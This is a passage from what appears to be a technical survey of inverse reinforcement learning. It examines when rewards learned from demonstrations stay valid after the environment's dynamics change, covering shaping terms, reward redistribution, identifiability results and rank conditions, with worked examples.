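If this advantage is the reward under any new dynamics T' on the same states and actions, no policy can return more than zero, because the advantage is never positive. The old optimal policies take a zero-reward action in every state, wherever T' sends them, so they return exactly zero and are optimal. A policy that takes a negative-reward action in some state has a negative return from that state. Under every T', the old optimal policies are therefore the only ones that are optimal from every state.

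Re-optimising such a reward requires solving a full planning problem, but only reproduces the old policy. In the three-state example, the advantage is 0 for left and −0.9 for right, so the agent goes left both before and after the swap. In the maze from the opening example, the dry-weather advantage keeps the robot climbing in the rain, just as copying the old policy would.

In the maze, the true reward also depends on the next state, which adds an extra part to the residual. The ramp's average true reward is 3 higher when dry than when wet, so this part is 3. The potential contributes −2.32, which brings the ramp's total residual to 0.68. Every other residual is zero. The bound therefore allows a loss of up to 6.8, and the robot loses 0.6.

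Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, prove a more general version while studying rewards that algorithms learn from human preferences. If the largest reward in every state is zero, the optimal policies are exactly those that always take a zero-reward action. They use the Bellman equation to show this. The best possible value of every state is zero, so Q*(s,a) equals the immediate reward.

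The new agent's discount factor also has no effect on the policy. If the expert discounted heavily and the new agent should be patient, the old advantage still produces the impatient policy. Knox and colleagues regard the advantage as a usable reward for the original task because it preserves the optimal policies there. They add that planning with it wastes computation, since the agent could pick the action with the highest advantage in each state.

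When the learned advantage contains errors, the largest estimate in some state may be slightly above or below zero. Planning on the estimates may then no longer give the same behaviour as picking the action with the highest estimate. The effect depends on the total reward the agent can collect by going round a loop. This qualifies the imitation result for new dynamics, because a change in dynamics can create loops. An action with an estimated advantage of +0.05 does little harm if it always moves the agent on, but if it now returns the agent to the same state, the agent can collect 0.05 on every step.

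The entropy-regularised expert has a similar result, with λ log π(a|s) as the reward, where π is the expert's policy under T. Suppose a new agent has the same entropy bonus and follows a policy π'. In each state, its expected reward plus bonus is

Σ π'(a|s) · λ log π(a|s) − λ Σ π'(a|s) log π'(a|s) = −λ Σ π'(a|s) log( π'(a|s) / π(a|s) )

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, which is zero if they agree and positive otherwise. The agent receives a penalty for every departure from the old policy and nothing otherwise. Its highest possible total is zero under any T', and it achieves this only by following π in every state it can reach.

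This works only if the bonus matches. Without the bonus, the agent is penalised wherever the expert's choice was uncertain, because log π is well below zero for every action there. The agent will tend to prefer routes on which the expert's choices were nearly certain, so its behaviour will depend on T'.

Fu and colleagues show how an algorithm ends up with this reward. Their method trains a classifier to tell an expert's actions from those of a learning agent, while the agent learns to fool the classifier. The classifier's estimate that an action came from the expert is

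exp f(s,a) / ( exp f(s,a) + π(a|s) )

where π is the learning agent's policy and f is the function that will serve as the reward. Once the agent matches the expert, the best the classifier can do is guess, so this ratio is ½ everywhere. That forces f(s,a) = log π(a|s), which is the entropy-regularised advantage with λ = 1. The algorithm has imitated the expert successfully, but its reward contains only the expert's policy, in logarithms. They describe this reward as heavily entangled with the training environment, and report that in several of their transfer experiments it merely encouraged mimicry.

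An advantage may depend on dynamics that no real environment has. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. This person prefers a step to the left. A learner that knows the real grid and treats the preference as an advantage will infer a large reward on the left-hand side, where there is nothing of value. In terms of the residual, T is the grid the person imagines and T' is the grid the robot moves in, so the reward can fail even if the environment never changes.

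### Removed, blocked and new actions

Some changes to an environment remove actions but leave T unchanged. After such a change, averaged shaping terms still do not affect which policy is best. Each remaining action has the same next-state probabilities as before, so E_T[Φ(s')] is still the correct average and δ is zero. The potential may now be a poor estimate of the states' values, but the result holds for any potential.

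This applies to the old advantage too. We can add a new starting state S in front of the three-state example. From S, the agent can go forward to A, or aside to a state D where acting gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. Going forward is worth 0.81 and going aside is worth 0.45, so the expert goes forward and then left. The advantages are 0 for forward, −0.36 for aside, 0 for left and −0.9 for right.

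If left is removed from A, an agent that goes forward can then only go right, so under the old advantage going forward is worth 0.9 × (−0.9) = −0.81. Going aside is worth −0.36, so the agent goes aside. This is correct, though the expert never did it. The gap of 0.45 is also the true gap. The imitation result does not apply because A no longer has a zero-reward action. Planning helps here, because an agent that picked the action with the highest advantage in each state would go forward into A and collect nothing.

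Removing an action is different from making it useless. Suppose a rockfall closes the ramp in the maze. If the robot's software deletes the ramp from the list of actions, the robot takes the corridor. If the ramp stays on the list but trying to climb it leaves the robot at the junction, the dynamics have changed. The old advantage still gives 0 for each attempt and −0.55 for the corridor, so the robot keeps trying the ramp forever and collects nothing, when the corridor would have given it 9. Moving a wall in a maze is usually a change of this second type, since the agent can still try to walk into the wall.

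New actions are also a problem, because a learned table r̃(s,a) has no entry for them and the old dynamics provide no average from which to compute one. Any default is a guess: if r̃ is the old advantage, zero makes the new action look as good as the expert's best one, and a large negative value ensures that the agent never tries it. A neural network will produce a value, but that value reflects how the network generalises. A reward of the form r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) avoids the problem because it depends only on states.

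### Which shaped rewards fail

Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a transition-based reward r(s,a,s') preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics, because both proofs of the 1999 theorem hold whatever the dynamics are. Fu and colleagues write the shaped reward in this form, so they are wrong to claim that if an algorithm recovers a shaped reward with a non-zero potential, there are new dynamics under which that reward and the true reward have different optimal policies.

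The paper's example uses a different kind of reward. In a deterministic environment, where each action leads to a single state T(s,a), the state-action reward is r(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s). If the dynamics change, this reward still includes the potential of the state to which the action used to lead. The added term is an averaged shaping term with only one state in the average, and it can change the best policy just as in the three-state example.

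The two forms are easy to confuse in deterministic environments. Skalse and colleagues point out that any potential can be used with state-action rewards in a deterministic environment, because the state and action determine the next state. The two forms then give identical rewards on every step the agent can take, and differ only when the dynamics change.

Fu and colleagues also observe that after the change, their example reward no longer differs from the true one by a shaping term. The policy is then no longer guaranteed to be optimal, but it may still be. With Φ(B) = 0.4 in the three-state example, the agent chooses correctly after the swap even though its reward is no longer shaping-equivalent to the true one.

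Their Theorem 5.2 has a similar problem. They call a reward "disentangled" if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every one of a set of dynamics, with the optimal policy defined for entropy-regularised agents. As they word it, the theorem is that a reward r'(s,a,s') that is disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. A counterexample is

r'(s,a,s') = r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

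This lowers every soft Q-value in a state by Φ(s) under any dynamics, by the Bellman proof, so it meets the condition in their theorem. Yet r' depends on s' unless Φ is constant. The theorem also needs the assumption, made in their appendix, that the true reward depends only on the state. Without that assumption, a true reward that penalizes the robot for using battery power would be a counterexample, since any reward is disentangled with respect to itself.

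The appendix proof uses one environment with three states and γ = 1. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and both A and B lead back to S. Leaving A gives +1 and leaving B gives −1, so the best policy cycles between S and A. Adding an averaged shaping term with potentials of 0 in S, 1 in A and −1 in B moves these rewards to the choice at S, so action a gives +1, action b gives −1 and the return steps give 0. If the two actions then swap destinations, the shaped reward still favours a, so the agent cycles through B and loses 1 per round under the original reward.

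The proof shows that one action-dependent reward fails under one change of dynamics. It does not cover every reward that depends on the action or the next state. A transition-based reward built from the same three potentials still works after the same swap, because it gives +1 for arriving in A whichever action leads there, so the agent switches to b.

A narrower version of the theorem is true. Suppose the true reward depends only on the state, and the learned reward is a state-action reward r'(s,a). Choose dynamics in which all the actions in a state lead to the same next state. Under the true reward, those actions are equally good, so the entropy-regularised agent takes each with the same probability. Under r', it does so only if r'(s,a) is the same for all of them. A state-action reward that works under all dynamics therefore cannot depend on the action. The counterexample is possible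 because its reward depends on the next state.

Later papers repeat the broader claim. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) introduces the ambiguity with the transition-based formula, then learns a state-only reward for robustness to new dynamics. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) concludes that shaped rewards depend on the dynamics, again from a state-action reward built with T(s,a). The loose wording does not undermine the algorithms, because the rewards at issue are mostly state-action rewards, for which the warning is correct. But it does make state-only rewards look like the only possible remedy.

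Making the reward depend only on the state does not fully solve the problem either, because the shaping term, averaged over next states, can also depend only on the state. An environment from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour has two states, 0 and 1, and a true reward of 1 in state 1. In training, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. The expert's actions have no effect, so its behaviour fits the true reward and its negative equally well. With γ = 0.9, shaping with potentials of 4.5 in state 0 and 6.5 in state 1 turns the true reward into its negative. In a new environment where the agent can choose to stay in state 1, an agent optimizing the negated reward leaves at every opportunity and collects about half the true reward it could. Any guarantee for state-only rewards, such as Theorem 5.1 of Fu and colleagues, therefore needs restrictions on the training dynamics.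 *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) includes deterministic dynamics among the conditions in its version of their result.

Transition-based rewards also have a weakness when they have to be learned. The formula γΦ(s') − Φ(s) gives the right reward for every transition, including those that never occur in training, but a learned reward can fit the training data without matching the formula on other transitions. In the three-state example, going right from A never leads to B before the swap, so the training data don't constrain the reward for that transition.

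Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a transition-based reward can fit the training behaviour perfectly and still have any average under the new dynamics. For the dry ramp, the data determine only that the average reward is 8. A reward of 0 for reaching the exit and 40 for sliding into the ditch also averages 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 40 = 8, so the expert behaves identically under it. In the rain, this average rises to 20, and the robot climbs the ramp to get the reward for sliding into the ditch.

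## What demonstrations from one environment reveal about the reward

An observer who watched an expert in one environment for long enough could learn the expert's policy to any precision. Cao and colleagues do this by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state, and similar counts give the transition dynamics T. The remaining problem is to find the rewards that could have produced this policy under T. The number of such rewards depends on whether the expert ever makes mistakes and whether the reward may depend on the next state.

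### A perfect expert

Ng and Russell described the full set of rewards that explain an optimal policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Fischer (2012) restates their condition for a state-only reward r. Number the actions so that the expert always takes action 1, and write T₁ and Tₐ for the tables of next-state probabilities under action 1 and another action a. The policy is optimal if, for every a,

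(T₁ − Tₐ)(I − γT₁)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γT₁)⁻¹ r is the value of each state under the expert's policy. The condition therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action. A constant reward gives every state the same value, so it satisfies the condition with both sides equal to zero, whatever the expert does.

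State-action rewards leave even more freedom. Cao and colleagues note that if each state has one optimal action, a reward of zero for all other actions and any positive number for that one will explain the policy. Skalse and colleagues give the general form, which amounts to choosing any function Ψ of the state and any set of penalties c:

r(s,a) = Ψ(s) − γE_T[Ψ(s')] − c(s,a)

The penalties must be zero for optimal actions and positive for the rest. Ψ is then the optimal value function, and −c is the advantage. This assumes that the expert takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Otherwise, an action the expert never takes might be equally good, and the zero reward fits the demonstrations again.

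The free penalties do no harm if an agent only needs an optimal policy for the same environment, but they matter if it has to choose among suboptimal policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that two rewards with the same optimal policies can rank the other policies differently, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions. In places the expert never visits, such as the corridor of the dry maze, the reward could be any value low enough to keep the expert out.

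### An expert that makes mistakes

The entropy-regularised expert reveals the size of these penalties, because it takes worse actions less often. Its softmax policy satisfies λ log π(a|s) = Q_soft(s,a) − V(s), where V is its soft value function. Replacing Q_soft(s,a) with r(s,a) + γE_T[V(s')] and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE_T[V(s')]

The observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour contains no information about V at all, since any function v can take its place. To see why, choose any v and define a reward by

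r_v(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE_T[v(s')]

Suppose that v is the soft value function for this reward. The soft Q-value of an action is then r_v(s,a) + γE_T[v(s')], which equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The smoothed maximum of these Q-values is

λ log Σ exp( log π(a|s) + v(s)/λ ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) = v(s)

because the probabilities sum to 1. So v does satisfy the soft Bellman equation for r_v, and with γ < 1 that equation has only one solution. The softmax then gives back the policy π. An expert pursuing r_v would behave exactly like the one in the demonstrations.

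Every state-action reward that produces π is on this list, because it has a soft value function that can serve as v. If v₁ and v₂ are two choices of v, the second reward minus the first is γE_T[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), with Φ = v₁ − v₂. Unlimited demonstrations therefore identify a state-action reward up to an averaged shaping term. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for a Boltzmann-rational expert.

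Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 4 actions, a state-action reward has 40 numbers. The policy has 3 independent probabilities per state, or 30 in total, so 10 numbers remain free, one for each state.

Setting v to zero gives λ log π, the reward that only reproduces the old policy, while setting v to the expert's real value function gives the true reward. In the three-state example, an expert with λ = 1 goes left about 71% of the time. It would behave the same way in this environment whether B had a reward of 1 or the reward favoured going left regardless of where that led.

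Even the part of the reward that behaviour reveals may take an impractical amount of data to estimate. An action whose soft Q-value is 20λ below the alternative is chosen about once in 500 million choices. A realistic set of demonstrations would show that the action is bad but not how bad.

### The undetectable changes form a subspace

The undetectable changes to a state-action reward are the averaged shaping terms, whose flat subspace Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe using two operators. E turns a function of the state into a function of state and action by copying v(s) to every action available in s. T replaces v with its average over next states. Every averaged shaping term then has the form

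(E − γT)v

and the subspace, called the image of E − γT, has one dimension per state, because no v except zero gives a term of zero. If v(s) = γE_T[v(s')] everywhere, the largest absolute value of v is at most γ times itself, so it must be zero.

The subspace also has a geometric relationship to policies. A policy's *occupancy measure* μ(s,a) is the discounted share of time it spends taking action a in state s, and its expected return is Σ μ(s,a) r(s,a) / (1 − γ). Every visit to a state is either a start there or an arrival from somewhere else, and as a result

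Σ μ(s,a) · ( v(s) − γE_T[v(s')] ) = (1 − γ) · (average of v over starting states)

for every policy. Adding an averaged shaping term therefore moves all returns by the same amount. In geometric terms, the undetectable directions are perpendicular to every difference between two occupancy measures.

The subspace of harmless reward changes depends on T, so a change that lies inside it under one set of dynamics may lie outside it under another. In the two-state environment where the expert's actions have no effect, both actions in a state have the same average next value, so the subspace contains every reward that depends only on the state, including the true reward and its negative. Now suppose that in a new environment the two actions in one of the states lead to different states. The term v(s) − γv(s') is then the same for both actions, as it must be for a reward that depends only on the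 state, only if v is equal in the two states. The old and new subspaces therefore share only the constant rewards, and replacing the true reward with its negative can change the optimal policy.

Constant rewards belong to the subspace under any dynamics if the task never ends. Whether another direction stays in the subspace when the dynamics change depends on the two environments.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

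A transition-based reward has many more numbers to determine. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 400 of them, and the policy still fixes only 30. Shaping accounts for 10 of the 370 that remain. Skalse and colleagues attribute the others to *S'-redistribution*, or successor-state redistribution, which is any change to the reward that preserves

Σ T(s'|s,a) · r(s,a,s')

for every state and action. Such a change can raise the reward for one outcome of an action and lower it for another. It can also set the reward for an impossible transition to anything, since that reward has a weight of zero in the sum. The expert's Q-values contain only these averages, so no redistribution ever shows up in behaviour.

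Redistribution and shaping are different kinds of ambiguity because a transition-based shaping term preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics, while a redistribution is guaranteed to preserve them only under the transition function T that defines it. The reward for sliding into the ditch, which fitted the dry-weather expert's behavior, was a redistribution. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that, for any target L(s,a), some redistribution of the true reward under T has an average of exactly L(s,a) under T' for every state and action whose next-state probabilities differ between T and T'.

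Suppose pressing a button opens a door nine times in ten and otherwise jams it, and the episode ends either way. The true reward is 1 for an open door and 0 for a jam, so the average is 0.9. In a new building the button works eight times in ten, and the true average is 0.8. To make the learned average −5 there, we need rewards x for opening and y for jamming that satisfy

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9

0.8x + 0.2y = −5

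The solution is x = 6.8 and y = −52.2. This reward explains the expert's behaviour perfectly in the first building, but in the second an agent would do nothing instead of pressing the button. Replacing −5 with +5 gives x = −3.2 and y = 37.8, and the agent would then press the button for the chance of a jam.

The same calculation proves the theorem for any number of outcomes. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the two equations always have a solution, however similar the distributions are. But smaller changes require larger rewards. If the new button works 89% of the time, a target of −5 requires x = 59.9 and y = −530.1. A limit on the size of rewards therefore rules out most targets. If the observer knows that every reward in the original example lies between −1 and 1, the learned average in the new building must be between 0.80 and 0.91.

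Redistribution disappears when the reward depends only on the state and action, as Skalse and colleagues point out, because there is no next state to redistribute over. This does not make state-action rewards safe. An averaged shaping term is the sum of two parts:

[ γΦ(s') − Φ(s) ] + γ( E_T[Φ(s')] − Φ(s') )

The first is an ordinary shaping term. The second is a redistribution because it averages to zero under T. Its average under T' is the residual δ that can reverse the agent's choice. A state-action reward can contain a redistribution only in this combination with shaping, so it has 10 free numbers in the example instead of 370.

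The theorem covers any data that can be computed from Q-values, including demonstrations from all three kinds of expert. It does not cover comparisons between individual transitions.

### Transfer and wrong models of the expert

The 2024 paper by Skalse and Abate, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the training environment from all others. In the training environment, the ambiguity is harmless because all the rewards that fit an entropy-regularised or Boltzmann-rational expert rank every policy in the same order.

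Two rewards that fit the training behaviour equally well can be as far apart as possible under the new dynamics, at distance 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if only one state has changed and only slightly. This can happen because the scale ignores the overall size of a reward, so a huge redistribution at one altered action, like the −530.1 for a jammed door, can outweigh everything else in the reward. The result rules out a guarantee for unrestricted transition-based rewards, but it does not show that a learning algorithm would choose such a reward.

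Skalse and Abate prove the same for a change in discount factor, after which shaping terms no longer cancel even if T does not change. The only exception is an environment where actions never affect the next state, since the agent never has to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later.

All these results assume that the observer has the right model of the expert. Skalse and Abate also work out which errors in that model still let the observer recover the right ranking of policies. Assuming the wrong λ does, because assuming twice the true λ only doubles the inferred reward, up to shaping. For both noisy models, this is the only error that never makes the ranking wrong. If the observer assumes a perfect expert, any error in the model can make the ranking wrong.

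Recovering only the optimal policies is easier. An observer who models the expert as Boltzmann-rational can do so for any expert that takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often. An entropy-regularised expert may not take the optimal actions most often. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while another gives no reward and leads to a state with ten actions that also give no reward and end the episode. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the entropy bonus from the ten actions adds 0.9 × log 10, or about 2.07, to the value of the second action. The expert therefore takes the second action about three times in four, and the observer wrongly concludes that it is better.

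The observer can also be wrong about T. If the expert acts under T₂ while the observer assumes T₁, then even an observer who guessed V correctly would infer a reward that is off by

γ( E_T₂[V(s')] − E_T₁[V(s')] )

This has the same form as the residual δ, even though nobody has transferred the reward to a new environment. Skalse and Abate prove that neither noisy model is robust to such an error, however small, or to a wrong discount factor. "Not robust" here means that at least one true reward would mislead the observer, though many others might not.

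### Continuous states and actions

The counting arguments assume finitely many states and actions, which excludes most robots. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identification result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Two rewards produce the same distribution of runs exactly when they differ by an averaged shaping term plus a second term that is zero, with probability 1, along the expert's runs. The potential in the shaping term may differ from step to step and is zero after the last one.

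The second term allows the reward to be wrong at a single steering angle, which hardly matters. But it also allows the reward to take any values in a region the expert cannot reach from its starting states. If new dynamics make that region reachable, the demonstrations provide no information about what the agent should do there.

The paper also covers rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed or distance from a kerb. A change in the weights is undetectable exactly when it changes the reward by one of these two kinds of term, or by a sum of them. With few features there may be no such change, and the demonstrations then determine the weights. The squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, but the paper's measure of error leaves out errors in undetectable directions, which more data does not reduce.

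### Which of the equivalent rewards an algorithm returns

Theorems that assume infinite data identify the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well, but not which of them an algorithm will return. That depends on where its search starts, what form of reward it allows and whether it is biased toward small or simple rewards.

When the starting state and dynamics are deterministic, a far-sighted expert fits the maximum entropy formula as well as a short-sighted one. *Fast Rates* shows that the log-probability of a run is then its total reward minus the optimal value at the start, all divided by λ. Cao and colleagues therefore go too far, for deterministic tasks, when they suggest that maximum entropy methods implicitly assume that v is constant and so treat the expert as caring only about the current step.

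One common type of algorithm, used in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper, repeatedly finds the best policy for the current reward, then raises the reward where the expert spends more time than that policy and lowers it where the expert spends less. Each adjustment is a difference between two occupancy measures, so it is perpendicular to the undetectable subspace. If the reward starts at zero, and we ignore sampling error and any cap on its size, it never gains an undetectable component, so the search ends at the equivalent reward with the smallest sum of squares, which may not be the true one.

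In the three-state example, where the only true reward is 1 in B, this procedure assigns rewards of about 0.25 to going left, −0.25 to going right, 0.22 to B and −0.22 to C. In total, left is worth 0.45 and right −0.45, so the gap is the correct 0.9 and the rewards fit the expert's behaviour perfectly. After the destinations swap, left is worth 0.05 and right −0.05, so the agent wrongly goes left, to C. If the procedure can adjust only the rewards for states, it assigns 0.5 to B and −0.5 to C. These rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, and after the swap the agent correctly goes right, to B.

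## Conditions under which a learned reward transfers

As the three-state example shows, two learners can fit the same expert perfectly even though only one finds a reward that transfers. Transfer therefore depends on the learner's assumptions or on what it observes in other environments.

### How much of the reward must be known

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learned state-action reward transfers exactly to every dynamics in a *full-dimensional* set only if the learner knows the true reward up to a constant. A full-dimensional set contains some dynamics together with every small variation on them. This result seems to conflict with the 1999 theorem, which allows any shaping term under any dynamics.

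A short argument reconciles the two. Suppose that adding Δ(s,a) to the true reward leaves the entropy-regularised policy unchanged under some dynamics and every small variation on them. Then Δ must be an averaged shaping term under each of these dynamics, though perhaps with a different potential Φ each time. Now suppose the next-state probabilities change for only one action in one state. A policy that never takes that action there is unaffected, so its discounted total of Δ from any state s stays the same. That total is −Φ(s), so the potential stays the same too. Δ hasn't changed either, so the action must still lead to the same average potential. But the change could have moved probability between any two next states, so all states must have the same potential, which makes Δ a constant.

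If Δ may also depend on the next state, the quantity whose average must stay the same becomes Δ(s,a,s') − γΦ(s'). Since probability can move between any two next states, this quantity can't depend on s', and it must equal −Φ(s). Hence Δ = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), an ordinary shaping term. In general, then, the reward must be known up to a shaping term. If the reward is a table with one entry per state and action, the only possible shaping terms are constants, because all others vary with the next state.

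Transition-based rewards are harder to learn, because demonstrations must also rule out redistributions of reward among an action's outcomes that leave the average reward unchanged. For example, a button might open a door nine times in ten in one building and eight times in ten in another, and jam it otherwise. Watching the expert in both buildings reveals that the average rewards for pressing the button are 0.9 and 0.8. If x is the reward for an open door and y is the reward for a jam, then 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9 and 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8, so x = 1 and y = 0. An action with ten possible outcomes would need at least ten environments.

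Most of the guarantees below avoid this problem by assuming a state-action reward, but that assumption can be false. For example, no single state-action reward explains the expert's behavior in both buildings, because pressing the button would need a reward of 0.9 in one and 0.8 in the other.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Theorem 5.1 of Fu and colleagues applies when the true reward and the learned one both depend only on the state. If the two rewards produce the same entropy-regularised policy in training, and the training dynamics are *decomposable*, then the two rewards produce the same policy under all dynamics.

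The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. Links also chain, so if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is linked to C.

The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same policy in training differ by an averaged shaping term, γE_T[Φ(s')] − Φ(s). Since neither reward depends on the action, this term can't either, so every action in a state must lead to the same average potential. In a deterministic environment, each action leads to one state, so all states reachable from s in one step have equal potentials. Linked states therefore have equal potentials, and if all states are linked, Φ is constant and the two rewards differ by a constant.

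A robot on a chessboard shows what happens without the links. If it must move to an adjacent square at every step, each move takes it to a square of the other colour, so no white square is linked to a black one. A learned reward could then include a bonus of 1 for every black square. Every route alternates between colours and collects the same bonus, so the expert's behaviour can't reveal it. If the robot is later able to stand still, it may stay on a black square to keep collecting the bonus. If the expert had also been able to stand still in training, each square would have been linked to its neighbours and the bonus would have shown up.

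The theorem as worded is false when transitions are random. Its proof still requires all the states reachable from s to have the same potential, but only the average potential of the next state has to be the same for each action. A counterexample is the two-state environment in which the expert's actions have no effect. Each state can lead to both states, so the dynamics are decomposable, but the negated reward fits as well as the true one.

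Cao and colleagues give a condition that also works for random transitions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) express it as a matrix test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If Tₐ is the matrix of next-state probabilities under action a, stacking the differences T₁ − T₂, T₁ − T₃ and so on gives one tall matrix. Its *rank*, the number of independent columns, must be |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. A potential then has the same average next-state value under every action only if it is constant. In the two-state environment, all the differences are zero, so the rank is 0 instead of the required 1. For deterministic dynamics, the test is equivalent to decomposability.

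Fu and colleagues also had to change their algorithm. Their classifier forces the learned function f to equal the advantage, and a function of the state alone can't do that, because the advantage depends on the action. They therefore split f into two learned parts:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The h terms absorb the shaping, and g is the reward to transfer. Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward and h recovers the value function, each up to a constant, if the environment is deterministic and decomposable and the true reward depends only on the state. In stochastic environments, f is only an estimate of the advantage from a single next state. Ni and colleagues avoid h by matching how often the expert visits each state, but their transfer guarantee comes from Theorem 5.1 and also assumes a state-only true reward.

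That assumption is the main weakness of the approach. Suppose that in the three-state example B and C both have a reward of 0, but going right uses battery power and has a reward of -1. The expert then prefers left by 1. A state-only learner can explain this by giving B a reward of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. After the swap, right leads to B, so the agent goes right and uses battery power to reach a state with no true reward. The learner has attributed the effect of an action to a state, which is the opposite of the state-action learner's mistake in the original example.

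Demonstrations can sometimes show that the assumption of a state-only reward is false. If two actions have identical next-state probabilities and the expert clearly prefers one, no state-only reward can explain the preference. Demonstrations can't show this in the battery example, because an expert that saves power and one that wants to reach B behave identically until the dynamics change.

### One reward, several environments

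Watching the expert both before and after the swap would settle the question. In the original three-state example, where B is worth 1, the expert with λ = 1 goes left about 71% of the time before the swap and right about 71% of the time after it. Writing r_L and r_R for the rewards for going left and right, these frequencies give

r_L + 0.9·r(B) − r_R − 0.9·r(C) = 0.9

r_R + 0.9·r(B) − r_L − 0.9·r(C) = 0.9

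Adding the equations gives r(B) − r(C) = 1, and subtracting them gives r_L = r_R. The expert therefore prefers B to C and doesn't care which way it goes.

In general, each environment leaves its own subspace of undetectable changes, and only a change that lies in both subspaces escapes an observer who sees both environments. Rolland and colleagues prove that the two subspaces share only the constants exactly when

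rank [ E − γ₁T₁ , E − γ₂T₂ ] = 2|S| − 1

where T₁ and T₂ are now the dynamics of the two environments, γ₁ and γ₂ are their discount factors, and the brackets mean that the two matrices stand side by side. Each contributes |S| columns, and the rank falls short of 2|S| by the dimension of the overlap. Cao and colleagues had already given an equivalent condition, but in a form that is hard to check. Unstructured environments seem to pass easily. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random cases with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time.

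The two experts can even act in the same environment if their discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂, differ. Suppose neither expert's behavior reveals a change to the reward, because the change is potential-based shaping with potential v for the first expert and w for the second. Since the change is the same for both, the average of γ₁v − γ₂w over next states must be the same for every action in a given state. If the environment passes the test for state-only rewards, γ₁v − γ₂w is then constant, and so is v − w. Because γ₁ ≠ γ₂, v and w must each be constant.

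In structured environments, the reward often can't be identified up to a constant. The three-state example and its swapped version don't determine the general level of reward in A or the shared level in B and C, because the agent never chooses how long to stay in any of these states. A more common obstacle is an *exogenous* variable, such as the weather, which changes over time unaffected by the agent or the rest of the state. A bonus for rainy days adds the same amount to every policy's expected return. Rolland and colleagues prove that with an exogenous variable, the reward can't be identified up to a constant from any number of experts.

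But the rainy-day bonus does no harm unless the agent gains some control over the weather, so full identification is a stronger condition than necessary here. Rolland and colleagues give a weaker condition that is both necessary and sufficient for transfer to a single known environment: every change to the reward that is undetectable in all the training environments must also be undetectable in the new one. In a model of a firm that chooses its investment while its productivity varies at random, two training environments gave a rank of 552, below the 799 required for full identification. The condition for transfer still held for a third environment with much more volatile productivity.

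Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features can also remove the remaining ambiguity. With three features (the firm's output, its remaining capital and its new investment), the same two environments determine the reward exactly, with no free constant.

All of this assumes that the expert pursues the same reward everywhere, and hidden constraints can break that assumption. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2023 paper considers experts that must keep some expected quantity below a limit, as a driver might keep the risk of an accident low. Such an expert behaves as if it had no limit but its reward included a penalty for each unit of that quantity, just large enough to keep it within the limit. A learner that doesn't know about the limit includes this penalty in the reward it learns. Under new dynamics, staying within the limit may require a different penalty, so the learned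 one can be too weak to keep the agent safe or stronger than necessary.

### How different the environments must be

A tiny change in the transition probabilities can change whether the rank condition holds, so checking it on estimated dynamics is unreliable. Rolland and colleagues therefore use the second-smallest singular value of the matrix instead of its rank. This value is zero when the condition fails. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the truth, the condition is guaranteed to hold when the value exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where |A| is the number of actions. With 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025.

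Satisfying the rank condition isn't enough when the demonstrations are finite, even if the dynamics are known perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show this by adding a second environment to the two-state one. The true reward is still 1 in state 1, and γ = 0.9. In the new environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises this probability to 0.25 + β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero.

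When β is small, however, the second expert's choices barely distinguish the reward from its negation. If β = 0.04, an expert with λ = 1 takes the special action about 49.1% of the time, and would take it about 50.9% of the time under the negated reward. After 400 observed choices, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, which is larger than the 1.8-point gap between these rates. The negated reward fits the first expert exactly and the second almost exactly, so a learner could easily return it.

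A third environment shows how much this can cost. In state 0 the agent can stay or move to state 1, and once in state 1 it remains there. With the negated reward, the agent stays in state 0 about 96% of the time. Averaged over the two starting states, it loses about 4.81 out of a possible 16.2, counting both reward and entropy bonus. (The formula printed in the paper puts the choice in state 1 instead. That would cost only about 1.1, so the 4.81 must refer to the version described here.)

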